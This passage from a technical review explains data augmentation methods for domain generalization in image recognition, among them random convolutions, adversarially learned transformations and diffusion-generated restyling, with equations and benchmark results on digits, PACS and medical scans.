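The new red value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The new green value is −0.1 and the new blue value is −0.5, so the grey pixel turns orange. A grass pixel with values (−0.5, 0.5, −1.0) becomes (−0.6, −0.2, 1.15), which is blue. Since every pixel of the same colour changes in the same way, the result is an orange elephant on blue grass, with all outlines intact. Larger kernels also mix neighbouring pixels, so they can blur or sharpen the picture or change its fine patterns.

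RandConv uses nearly the same consistency loss as AugMix, but all three versions of the image are random, and the classification loss uses one of them instead of the original. Xu and colleagues sum the three divergences instead of averaging them, so their usual weight of $\lambda = 10$ corresponds to 30 in AugMix's formula.

### Why shapes survive

Xu and colleagues define a basic shape as a cluster of pixels with similar local texture, such as a wheel or a windscreen. A filter preserves these shapes if patches that look alike still look alike after filtering, and patches that look different still look different.

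The first half of this condition follows from the fact that convolution is linear. Write the patch around pixel $i$ as a list $p_i$ of $3k^2$ numbers and the kernel as a table $U$ with three rows. The new pixel is then $U p_i$, and the difference between two new pixels is

$$U p_i - U p_j = U\,(p_i - p_j)$$

Identical patches produce identical new pixels, and slightly different patches usually produce slightly different ones. The pixels on an elephant's flank have similar surroundings, so they get similar new colours, whatever those colours are.

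The second half holds less reliably. Xu and colleagues study the ratio between the distance of two patches after filtering and their distance before:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\|U p_i - U p_j\|}{\|p_i - p_j\|}$$

If this ratio were the same for all pairs of patches, the filter would preserve their relative distances perfectly. Xu and colleagues prove that it stays within bounds with high probability. For 1,000 patches and weights of variance 1, the bounds are 0.01 and 5.8. This is a weak guarantee, because at a ratio of 0.01 two clearly different patches become almost indistinguishable. They therefore also measured the ratio on 1,000 images from PACS, and for most images at least 80% of the pairs had ratios between 0.56 and 2.87.

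Larger kernels unavoidably lose some information. A 7×7 kernel reduces the 147 numbers in a patch to three, so many different patches must produce the same new pixel. A 1×1 kernel turns three numbers into three, so it almost always keeps different colours distinct.

Kernel size also determines the smallest shape that survives. A kernel mixes everything within its width, so smaller details blend into their surroundings. Xu and colleagues show a picture of a triangle filled with cobblestones. A small kernel preserves the individual stones, while a large one distorts them but preserves the triangle. The stones are shapes at one scale and texture at another, so the method draws the kernel size at random.

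The effect also depends on image size. A 7-pixel kernel covers about 3% of the width of a photograph 224 pixels wide, but about 22% of a digit image 32 pixels wide.

### Digits

Xu and colleagues trained a small network, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, on 10,000 MNIST digits. Random convolutions raised its average accuracy on the four other digit collections from 53.5% to 72.9%. The best earlier method in their comparison, which generates images that are hard for the network, reached 59.5%.

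The gains fit the theory fairly well. Accuracy rose most on MNIST-M (from 58.9% to 87.8%), where only the colours and backgrounds are new. It rose least on USPS (from 79.3% to 83.4%), where the digits are as plain as in MNIST but have different shapes.

The paper also reports the average accuracy for simpler versions of the method:

| Training | Replacement variant | Blending variant |
|---|---|---|
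| 1×1 kernels only | 70.6% | 69.3% |
| Kernel widths 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| All four widths, with consistency loss | 72.0% | 72.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from 1×1 kernels, which randomly recolour the image. Larger kernels, which change surface patterns, add at most two points. Ordinary random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation gave only 57.0%, probably because they leave a white digit on a black background looking much the same. A random 1×1 kernel can turn it into, for example, a red digit on a cyan background or a dark digit on a light one.

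Xu and colleagues chose their settings using accuracy on these same four collections, which slightly inflates the result. But each choice changed the average by two points at most, so these choices can't explain a gain of 19 points.

### Photographs and sketches

On ImageNet-Sketch, the accuracy of an AlexNet trained from scratch on ImageNet photographs rose from 10.3% to 18.1% with the replacement variant and to 16.9% with the blending variant. An AlexNet trained on the repainted images of Geirhos and colleagues reached 17.6%, so the random filters did about as well as style transfer with much less effort. With a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 28.8% with replacement and to 30.7% with blending, which still left more than two thirds of the sketches misclassified.

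Xu and colleagues also tested AlexNet on images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. The share of its decisions that followed the shape rose from 25% to 48% with replacement and to 55% with blending, which supports their explanation of why the method works. However, shape bias and accuracy are only loosely linked, since the AlexNet trained with blending did slightly worse on the sketches than the one trained with replacement.

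For PACS, an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on three of the four domains together. When sketch was the domain left out, blending without the consistency loss raised accuracy from 55.3% to 69.7%. Random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation alone achieved about half of this gain, reaching 62.4%. Blending changed accuracy on the other three domains by less than two points. Adding the consistency loss raised sketch accuracy to 72.0% but lowered accuracy on the other domains.

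Xu and colleagues suspected that part of the problem on PACS came from the ImageNet training, during which the network had already become biased towards texture. They therefore used random convolutions in that first stage as well. The sketch results for AlexNet, with the replacement variant in the first stage and the blending variant with the consistency loss in the second, were as follows:

| First stage, on ImageNet | Second stage, on PACS | Accuracy on sketches |
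|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 55.3% |
| Ordinary | RandConv | 72.0% |
| RandConv | Ordinary | 69.2% |
| RandConv | RandConv | 76.1% |

A network trained once with random convolutions on ImageNet thus kept most of the benefit when it later learned a new task with ordinary training. This is useful because many people start from a network that somebody else has trained. The network did slightly worse on photographs, where accuracy after ordinary second-stage training fell from 86.8% to 84.5%. Xu and colleagues expected this, since texture helps when the test images resemble those in ImageNet. They also warn that the method may do harm in tasks that depend on fine texture, such as telling similar species apart.

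### Repeating one small kernel

The larger kernels in RandConv add little, and Choi, Das and colleagues argue in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) that they are the wrong way to get more variety. All the weights of a 7×7 kernel come from the same distribution, so a pixel in the corner of the patch influences the result as much, on average, as the pixel in the centre. The output easily fills with artificial patterns that hide the object. In the paper's digits test, accuracy dropped sharply when the kernel size was increased.

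Their method, Pro-RandConv, applies a 3×3 kernel several times in a row, with the number of passes drawn at random from 1 to 10. Ten passes cover a patch 21 pixels wide, but pixels near its centre have far more influence than those at the edge. A kernel with only one row shows why. If its weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$, applying it twice gives the same result as one five-pixel kernel with the weights

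$$a^2,\quad 2ab,\quad b^2 + 2ac,\quad 2bc,\quad c^2$$

Each of the outermost pixels contributes to the result in one way, while the central pixel contributes in three. This imbalance grows with more passes, so the new pixel still depends mostly on what was originally at that position.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Choi and colleagues also tried drawing new weights for every pass, which concentrates the influence at the centre in the same way but did no better than RandConv. Only repeating the same kernel helped. They suggest that repetition strengthens a single change, so the number of passes controls how strong it is. For example, a kernel that sharpens the image a little will sharpen it more with each pass. Different kernels instead combine unrelated changes, and the object soon becomes hard to recognise.

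The full method adds further random changes to each pass. The first is a set of random offsets: each weight applies to a point slightly to the side of its usual pixel, and the shifts vary smoothly across the image. This bends outlines a little, so Pro-RandConv no longer leaves shape alone. The second is a contrast step, which rescales each colour channel to mean 0 and variance 1 and then changes it at random:

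$$x'' = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{x' - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are random numbers, and $\tanh$ maps the result into the range from −1 to 1. The method also shrinks the outer weights of the 3×3 kernel by a random amount, which Choi and colleagues call smoothing. It trains on the original and altered images together and uses no consistency loss.

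On the digits test, Choi and colleagues used a different small network, LeNet, and reran RandConv for comparison:

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYNTH | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.5% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 78.2% | 52.0% |
| RandConv | 61.7% | 84.5% | 67.9% | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| Repeated, new weights each pass | 60.7% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 88.2% | 74.7% |
| Repeated, same weights | 65.7% | 76.3% | 77.1% | 94.0% | 78.3% |
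| Pro-RandConv, full method | 69.7% | 82.3% | 79.8% | 93.7% | 81.4% |

Pro-RandConv's gain over RandConv comes from the three datasets whose digits are shaped differently from MNIST's. It did slightly worse than RandConv on MNIST-M, where only colours and backgrounds differ.

Smoothing improved accuracy more than the added variety did. It raised the average from 78.3% to 80.0% by itself, and the offsets and contrast step together added another 1.3 points. Without smoothing, both additions lowered accuracy, so on images this small, extra variety helped only after Choi and colleagues had limited how much each kernel could damage the image.

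The improvement was smaller on PACS. A ResNet-18 trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, with each domain held out in turn, averaged 81.5% with ordinary training, 82.4% with RandConv and 84.3% with Pro-RandConv. On sketches alone, RandConv was slightly ahead of Pro-RandConv, at 77.9% to 76.7%. The two methods take about the same time to train. On the digits, one training step took 3.3 milliseconds with ordinary training, 13.0 with RandConv and 12.0 with Pro-RandConv. Most of RandConv's extra time goes into computing the consistency loss.

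### From street scenes to medical scans

Random convolutions also help with segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Choi and colleagues trained a network on street scenes from a video game and tested it on four other collections, three of which show real streets. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area the two cover. The average was 29.9 with ordinary training, 30.8 with RandConv and 36.2 with Pro-RandConv. It rose to 36.6 when they left out Pro-RandConv's offsets, which move the outlines in the image but not in the labels.

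Many competing methods for this task borrow styles from real photographs, whereas random filters need no outside images. Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that borrowing these styles gives the competing methods an unfair advantage, since the test images are real photographs too.

Much recent work with random convolutions is in medical imaging, which suits the theory well because a CT scan and an MRI scan of the same person show organs with the same shape but different brightness and texture. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation*, considered RandConv too simple because a single convolution can only change brightness linearly. Their version, GIN, passes the scan through four small random convolutions with a non-linear function in between. They then blend two such versions of the same scan in proportions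 that vary smoothly from place to place, so different regions change differently.

Ouyang and colleagues report Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 100. For abdominal organs, models trained on CT and tested on MRI scored 77.3 with ordinary training, 80.7 with RandConv and 86.3 with their full method. For prostate scans from different hospitals, the scores were 56.6, 57.7 and 70.4.

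Applying the same filter to the whole image has another limitation, which Thaler, Urschler and colleagues (2025) illustrate with heart scans in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*. In their MRI example, the two ventricles look alike and the heart muscle stands out, whereas in the CT scan the right ventricle looks like the muscle and the left ventricle stands out. No single filter can turn the MRI image into the CT image, because regions that look the same before filtering also look the same afterwards, which is also why filtering preserves shapes.

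Thaler and colleagues therefore use the training labels to give each organ its own random filter, and soften the borders between organs so that a model can't find them just from sharp edges. On the abdominal scans, their method scored 89.5 when trained on CT and tested on MRI, and 87.6 in the other direction, compared with 86.3 and 80.4 for the method of Ouyang and colleagues. Part of the gain comes from a separate step that adjusts the brightness of each test scan to match the training scans. The approach also needs a label for every pixel, which ordinary image classification datasets don't provide.

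An outside test gives a more mixed picture. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, compared GIN with and without the regional blending on six kinds of change. They tuned each method's main setting and used strong standard augmentation throughout. The Dice scores were:

| Change between training and test | Ordinary training | GIN | GIN with regional blending |
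|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 65.1 | 66.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, different phase | 25.3 | 41.1 | 50.3 |
| Brain tumours, different type of MRI | 38.9 | 29.9 | 44.7 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 17.9 | 37.6 |
| Heart, milder to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Prostate, different hospitals | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.1 |

GIN alone helped a great deal in two cases and did clear harm in two others, but GIN with regional blending beat ordinary training in every case. Blending makes the images even more varied, so too much variety probably did not cause the harm. The results fit Thaler and colleagues' argument that the contrast between regions also has to change.

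However, Diaz and colleagues found that blending made training take 450% longer. Their own method gives the network the original scan and features from a frozen pre-trained model, and randomly hides some of these inputs during training. It scored higher than GIN with blending on five of the six changes and lengthened training by only 26%.

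## The case for learned and generated transformations

AugMix and random convolutions both use a set of transformations fixed before training. AugMix can't turn a photograph into a line drawing, for example, because its operations only make changes such as tilting the image or reducing the number of tones. A random filter can recolour an elephant but can't exaggerate its trunk. Sampling more transformations from the set won't help if the test images differ from the training images in a way the set doesn't cover.

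*Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2022) argues that variety is necessary but not sufficient when there is only one training domain. A developer who knows that the test images will be rotated can train on rotated images. In single-source domain generalization, the developer doesn't know how the test images will differ, so any fixed set of transformations is a guess about the test domain.

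Such guesses gave uneven results on the digits test. AugMix averaged 54.6% on the four unseen digit collections, barely above ordinary training and far behind random convolutions. It raised accuracy on USPS from 79.3% to 96.1%, but lowered it on SVHN from 33.4% to 26.0%. On Office-Home, AugMix did better than random convolutions. One could not tell from the MNIST training images which method to choose.

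Critics of fixed sets of transformations have proposed two remedies. One is to search during training for transformations that the current classifier fails on. The other is to add images from a generator trained on far more images than the classifier's training set contains.

### Adversarial changes to pixels

Classifiers usually have a high loss on images from an unfamiliar domain, so adversarial augmentation looks for altered training images with a high loss and trains on those. However, an altered image can have a high loss without resembling anything in the test domain.

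Volpi and colleagues state the aim as a worst-case problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, D(P, P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta; (X, Y))\big]$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the training images, $D$ a distance between distributions, $\theta$ the weights of the classifier and $\ell$ its loss. The objective is to minimize the classifier's loss on the worst distribution within distance $\rho$ of $P_0$. A solution protects against every test domain within that distance, but gives no guarantee for domains outside it.

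In practice, the method repeatedly changes the pixels of each image $x$ a little:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x \Big\{ \ell(\theta; (x, y)) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \|z(x) - z(x_0)\|^2 \Big\}$$

The first term in the braces pushes the image towards a higher loss, and the second, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps it close to the original $x_0$. The second term measures distance between features $z$, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. Colouring a grey digit changes every pixel but should change these features very little, so the method should allow it. On digits, Volpi and colleagues took 15 such steps per image, added the results to the training set, trained the classifier further and repeated the process. Measuring distance in features gave better results on unseen domains than measuring it in pixels.

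The method improved accuracy on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYNTH for every value of $\gamma$ that Volpi and colleagues tried, but reduced it on USPS, whose digits look most like the training images. $\gamma$ is hard to choose because the right radius depends on the unknown test domain. They also trained seven networks with values from 1 down to 0.000001 and used whichever was most confident about each test image.

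These altered images tend to stay close to the originals, and a result in the same paper helps to explain why. When $\gamma$ is large, the features of an image move by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_j p_j w_j - w_y\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, $w_j$ holds the final-layer weights for that class, and $w_y$ holds those for the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the sum is almost equal to $w_y$ and the two terms nearly cancel. Images that the network already classifies with confidence therefore hardly move.

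Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, identify the pull towards the original as the main obstacle. Their method, M-ADA, adds a push in the other direction. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the training domain. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so M-ADA rewards altered images for having a large reconstruction error. This more than doubled the measured distance between the altered images and the training domain, from 0.032 to 0.078. The digit results show the effect of each part:

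| Training | Average accuracy on unseen digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% |
| Volpi and colleagues | 54.6% |
| M-ADA without the push away from the training domain | 55.4% |
| M-ADA without the limit on feature distance | 58.7% |
| M-ADA | 59.5% |

Removing the push lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, while removing the limit lowered it by only 0.8, so the altered images had indeed been too close to the training data. But distance helps only up to a point. Accuracy was highest with three rounds of altered images and fell with more, and it also dropped slightly when Qiao and colleagues strengthened the push past its best value.

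Even with the push, M-ADA remained well behind random convolutions on digits. It also seems weaker than AugMix on corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the average error by a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.6%, while AugMix more than halved the error of a similar type of network. The two tests used slightly different sets of corruptions, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that such methods lack variety and, by design, protect only against small changes.

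### ALT: searching for a transformation

Gokhale and colleagues keep the search but change what it adjusts. Their method is called ALT, for adversarially learned transformations. It passes the training images through a small second network, $g$, whose output is another image, and searches over the weights of $g$ instead of over pixels. This network has five convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels and a simple non-linear function. For each batch of 32 training images, ALT does the following:

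1. Give $g$ new random weights.
2. Pass the batch through $g$, then through the classifier, and calculate the loss.
3. Change the weights of $g$ a little to increase the loss. Repeat this ten times, leaving the classifier as it is.
4. Update the classifier, using both the original images and the output of $g$.

If $\phi$ stands for the weights of $g$ and $f$ for the classifier, steps 2 and 3 look for

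$$\max_\phi \; \ell\big(f(g(x; \phi)), y\big) - TV\big(g(x; \phi)\big)$$

The total variation, $TV$, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Random noise has a high total variation, so subtracting $TV$ discourages $g$ from causing misclassifications by just adding noise. ALT controls the strength of the alteration through the small number of steps, with no explicit limit on the distance from the original image. The fresh random weights start the search from a new point for every batch.

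Pixel-level methods can tailor a separate pattern of noise to each image, whereas ALT passes all 32 images in the batch through the same $g$, so it has to find one alteration that makes the classifier worse on the batch as a whole. This makes the alteration more like a change of style.

$g$ is still limited to local changes, because its five layers of 3×3 kernels make each new pixel depend on a patch 11 pixels wide. That is about a third of the width of a digit image but only 5% of the width of a photograph. ALT can change an elephant's colours and surface patterns and thicken or blur its outline, but it can't lengthen its trunk. Gokhale and colleagues suggest that larger domain shifts may need a more complex network.

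With zero search steps, $g$ is a stack of random filters with a non-linear function between them. Gokhale and colleagues point out that it behaves much like RandConv. It is even closer to GIN, the version with several random layers that Ouyang and colleagues designed for medical scans. Any advantage ALT has over this kind of random variety must therefore come from its ten search steps.

ALT can also work together with a pre-defined method. The classifier then makes three predictions: $p_c$ for the original image, $p_r$ for a version altered by AugMix or RandConv, and $p_g$ for the version from $g$. With equal weights, the consistency loss compares each prediction with their average, $p_{mix}$:

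$$L_{KL} = KL(p_{mix} \,\|\, p_c) + KL(p_{mix} \,\|\, p_r) + KL(p_{mix} \,\|\, p_g)$$

This resembles AugMix's loss, but with the two distributions in each divergence swapped. ALT's penalty therefore has no upper limit, so a single badly misclassified image can influence training much more. The full loss weights the consistency term by 0.75 and the classification loss by 0.25. The classifier first trains normally, for 1,250 of the 10,000 iterations on digits.

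### What the search gains on digits

Gokhale and colleagues report these accuracies after training on MNIST:

| Training | MNIST-M | SVHN | USPS | SYNTH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9% | 33.4% | 79.3% | 42.4% | 53.5% |
| AugMix | 53.4% | 26.0% | 96.1% | 42.9% | 54.6% |
| M-ADA | 67.9% | 42.6% | 78.5% | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| RandConv | 87.8% | 57.6% | 83.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| ALT alone | 74.3% | 52.3% | 95.0% | 68.4% | 72.5% |
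| ALT with RandConv | 76.9% | 53.8% | 95.4% | 69.4% | 73.9% |
| ALT with AugMix | 76.0% | 55.0% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 74.4% |

Searching over a network's weights clearly works better than searching over pixels, beating M-ADA by 13 points. Random variety comes much closer. On digits, RandConv is 0.4 points ahead of ALT, although Gokhale and colleagues write that ALT alone outperforms the best earlier methods on all their benchmarks. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the two are best regarded as equal.

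RandConv and ALT reach this equal average in different ways, with RandConv far better on MNIST-M and ALT far better on USPS. Pro-RandConv, which involves no search, differs from RandConv in the same way as ALT. It beat RandConv by 6.6 points in its own digits test, whereas the best version of ALT beat RandConv by 1.5. The digit results therefore don't show that a search is necessary. ALT's lead over the fixed methods was clearer on PACS.

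The combination with AugMix is more impressive, since it gave the best result in the table even though AugMix alone gained about one point over ordinary training. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that the choice of pre-defined method hardly matters when ALT is used, which would remove much of the guesswork they object to.

In tests of its main settings on digits, ALT did best with around 20 search steps, although the main experiments used 10, and it beat the earlier methods at every value tried from 5 to 25. Giving all the weight to the searched images worked better than giving it all to the pre-defined ones, and using both worked best. Increasing the weight of the consistency loss helped until the weight reached 1, which removed the classification loss and reduced accuracy to chance.

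The depth of $g$ had little effect. In the paper's supplement, Gokhale and colleagues report that ALT with RandConv averaged 72.8% with two layers, 73.7% with three and between 73.9% and 74.2% with four to six. There was no consistent trend on PACS or Office-Home either. Deeper networks should have helped more if the transformation's complexity were the bottleneck, though even six small convolutional layers can't redraw an object.

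### AdvST: searching for the strength of ordinary operations

*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) applies the search to the kind of operations that AugMix uses. It starts with 12 standard image operations, such as rotating, scaling, shifting and changing the contrast. Nine of these have adjustable strengths, described by 13 numbers in total. AugMix draws these strengths at random, while AdvST searches for those that make the images hardest to classify.

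For each training image, AdvST picks a random chain of one to three operations and then adjusts their strengths in up to 20 steps for digits or 50 for photographs. As in the method of Volpi and colleagues, each step increases the loss while a penalty keeps the network's features close to those of the original image. An elephant, for example, might be hardest to recognise when tilted by 25 degrees and tinted slightly green. The classifier then trains on the original images and the altered images from the last few rounds.

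A pixel-level search can change all of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a colour photograph 224 pixels wide. AdvST adjusts only a handful of transformation settings, but its images end up much further from the originals because a single setting can rotate or recolour the whole picture. In Zheng and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the network's features for the digits, images from pixel-level methods lay close to MNIST, while those from AdvST spread over much of the area occupied by the other digit collections.

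AdvST averaged 80.1% on the unseen digits, compared with 66.4% for RandAugment and 54.6% for the method of Volpi and colleagues. Part of this gain comes from two loss terms that AdvST adds. One groups images of the same class together in the network's features, and the other discourages overconfident predictions. Zheng and colleagues separated the effects of the transformations and the loss terms in a closely related version of their method. Replacing pixel changes with standard operations raised accuracy from 59.3% to 77.0%, and adding the two loss terms raised it to 80.0%.

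It's less clear how much the search itself contributes. The natural control would use the same 12 operations at random strengths, with everything else unchanged. RandAugment comes close, but it uses a different list of operations, and the choice of operations matters a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues removed one operation at a time, average accuracy fell every time. Scaling mattered most for USPS, whose digits are larger than MNIST's, and colour changes mattered most for MNIST-M. Removing shifts reduced accuracy on SYNTH but improved it on MNIST-M.

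Gokhale and colleagues' objection to fixed sets also applies to AdvST, because people still choose the operations whose strengths the search adjusts. The best choice depends on the test domain, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that adding operations could harm performance on particular domains.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on the photographs in PACS and, separately, on the "real" domain of DomainNet:

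| Training | PACS art | PACS cartoon | PACS sketch | PACS average | DomainNet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volpi and colleagues | 58.0% | 25.3% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| AugMix | 63.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% | 40.8% | 26.5% |
| RandAugment | 67.8% | 28.9% | 37.0% | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| AdvST | 69.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 27.1% |

AdvST's lead over AugMix is 23 points on PACS but less than one point on DomainNet, which has 345 classes instead of seven. On DomainNet's quickdraw images, AdvST scored 5.9%, slightly below AugMix's 6.3%. The extra loss terms also make the PACS result harder to interpret, because Zheng and colleagues measured each term's effect separately only on digits.

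### Changing the training instead of the images

A later method improves AdvST's results without changing its transformations. It adjusts the learning rate, which sets how far the classifier's weights move at each training step (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*).

They imagine training the same network twice from almost identical starting weights. The small difference between the two copies may shrink or grow as training goes on. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate of this change. If $\delta_t$ is the difference at step $t$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $H$ the matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, then approximately

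$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_t$$

In one dimension, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2 shrink the difference to 0.8 of its size at each step, which gives an exponent of $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$. With a curvature of 0.5, the factor is 0.95 and the exponent is about −0.05. Training is stable when the exponent is negative, but tiny differences grow when it is positive. Zhang and colleagues aim for values just below zero, which they expect to produce more general features. Whenever the exponent rises, they reduce the learning rate so that training explores that region in smaller steps. With their usual setting, a rise from −0.22 to −0.05 would reduce the rate by about 1.7%.

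Compared with AdvST, this raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 69.5% on PACS, from 52.6% to 54.4% on Office-Home and from 27.2% to 28.2% on DomainNet. (The PACS figure for AdvST is higher here because it is an average over all four choices of training domain, not just photographs.) The gain was much larger with only 10% of the PACS training images, where accuracy rose from 49.3% to 58.7%.

The transformations were identical in each pair, so these gains come entirely from the training procedure. The choice of optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, also affected accuracy. With AdvST's transformations on PACS, accuracy was 67.1% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 62.3% with RMSprop, a common alternative. A new augmentation method's lead of two or three points may therefore have little to do with the augmentation.

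AdvST did worse than a simpler method when Zhang and colleagues trained on three PACS domains and tested on the fourth. It averaged 81.1%, while the pixel-level method of Volpi and colleagues averaged 83.0%. Strong alterations found by search seem to be most useful when the training set has little variety of its own.

### Restyling images with a text-to-image model

The searches described so far use only the training images and a set of filters or editing operations, so they have no information about what a sketch looks like. Text-to-image models have that information because they were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

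Most of the methods in this area use Stable Diffusion, which belongs to a type of generator called a diffusion model. Such a model learns by removing noise. During its training, a program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases. At 0.64, the mixture contains 0.8 times the image and 0.6 times the noise, so the image is still visible. At 0.04, it contains 0.2 times the image and 0.98 times the noise, so little of the image is visible. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and a caption. To create a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by a written prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduces the computation.

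Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, describe the ways in which researchers use these models for augmentation. The simplest is to create images from a prompt such as "a photo of an elephant". The results often don't match the real training data well, so most methods now start from a real image instead. They do this in one of three ways:

- SDEdit adds some noise to a photograph and lets the model remove it again, guided by a prompt. With a little noise, the elephant keeps its pose and outline. With a lot, the model is free to draw a different elephant.
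- InstructPix2Pix follows written instructions for editing a picture, such as to make it look like a page from a colouring book. Its developers trained it on pairs of images with an instruction for each pair.
- DDIM inversion works out which noise would have produced a given image. A program can then edit that noise, or blend the noise from two images, and turn the result back into a picture.

Unlike a random filter, these methods can change the medium, background and viewpoint, but they depend on what the generator has learned to produce. Li, Shi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produces good images of common things such as aeroplanes and cats, but often fails with specialised classes such as the sage thrasher (a bird) or the lymphocyte (a white blood cell).

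Additional training on real examples can help in such cases. A lightweight option, textual inversion, leaves the model unchanged and learns only an artificial word that replaces the class name in the prompt. A stronger option also changes the network that removes the noise, usually by training a small set of added weights. For classes the model already generates well, however, further training on a few images can reduce the variety of the output.

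Most of this work addresses a shortage of training images, not a change of domain. Extra pictures of elephants can improve a classifier trained on few examples, even if the new pictures all look like ordinary photographs. A gain from generated images therefore doesn't by itself show that new styles caused it.

### Learned prompts: PAPT

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, apply text-to-image models directly to the single-source problem. They object to writing prompts by hand, because nobody can list all the possible styles and some are hard to put into words. Their method, PAPT, learns the prompts instead. It has three stages:

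1. For each class, learn an artificial word from the training images, so that "a photo of a *" produces that class.
2. Learn a second artificial word for a style, so that "a photo of a * in the style of †" produces the same class with a new appearance.
3. Store the new style and learn another that differs from all those in the store.

The store starts with hand-picked watercolour, oil painting and pixelation styles. The search for each new style uses a category loss, which keeps the image recognisable as its class, and a style loss, which is meant to push the image away from the stored styles. The classifier then trains on both the original and generated images.

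PAPT's style loss, as printed, doesn't quite match its description. PAPT calculates a probability $p_i$ for each stored style, based on how closely the new image resembles it, and minimises $\sum_i \log p_i$. These probabilities add up to one, so they can't all fall at once. With two stored styles, an even split gives −1.39, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give −2.41, so the loss is lower for an image that closely matches one of the stored styles. The learned styles may still help, but it's uncertain whether that is because they differ from the earlier ones.

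Xu, Cheng and colleagues tested the parts of PAPT on PACS with a ResNet-18. Each column below names the single training domain, and the accuracy is the average over the other three. The last row gives their figures for Pro-RandConv:

| Training images | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 34.0% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| With images from "a photo of a [class]" | 40.2% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 58.8% |
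| With learned classes and hand-written styles | 55.6% | 68.9% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
| With one learned style added | 58.7% | 69.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| PAPT, full method | 62.1% | 69.8% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| Pro-RandConv | 57.1% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 62.9% | 68.9% |

The largest gain is in the sketch column, where plain generated photographs raised accuracy from 27.5% to 66.9%. They added photographs to training data that otherwise contained only sketches, and variety had little to do with the gain. When the training domain was photographs, plain generated photographs added only six points, and most of the improvement came from the styles and learned prompts.

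PAPT's lead over Pro-RandConv also comes from the results for training on sketches. Averaged over the other three training domains, Pro-RandConv is slightly ahead, at 70.9% to 70.2%, so repeating a random 3×3 filter a few times worked about as well on average as using a large generator. However, the generator leads by five points when the training images are photographs, which is the practical case.

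The best evidence for generated images comes from VLCS, a benchmark that combines four collections of photographs with five shared classes. The collections differ mainly in background and viewpoint, which filters and colour changes can't alter. AugMix reached 59.5% there, the same as ordinary training, as critics of random variety would predict. In PAPT's ablation tests, accuracy rose from 62.0% with the original images to 68.3% with plain generated ones and 73.4% with the full method. Thus 6.3 of the 11.4 points gained came without any learned prompts.

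The Office-Home results were more mixed. With a ResNet-50, PAPT averaged 62.0%, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training and 58.3% for the best earlier method. But when the training images were real-world photographs, PAPT reached only 60.9%, 1.5 points above ordinary training and 3.6 points below that earlier method.

PAPT can also learn from several domains at once. On DomainNet, with five domains for training and one for testing, it raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 50.2%, while the best earlier method reached 46.7%. All of these comparisons depend on what the generator had already learned about the test domains, which a method such as AugMix can't use.

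The learned styles don't seem very sensitive to the initial styles. When Xu, Cheng and colleagues replaced these with printmaking, line art and pastel, accuracy on PACS fell from 72.7% to 72.6%. With ink drawing, cyber art and realism, it was 72.1%.

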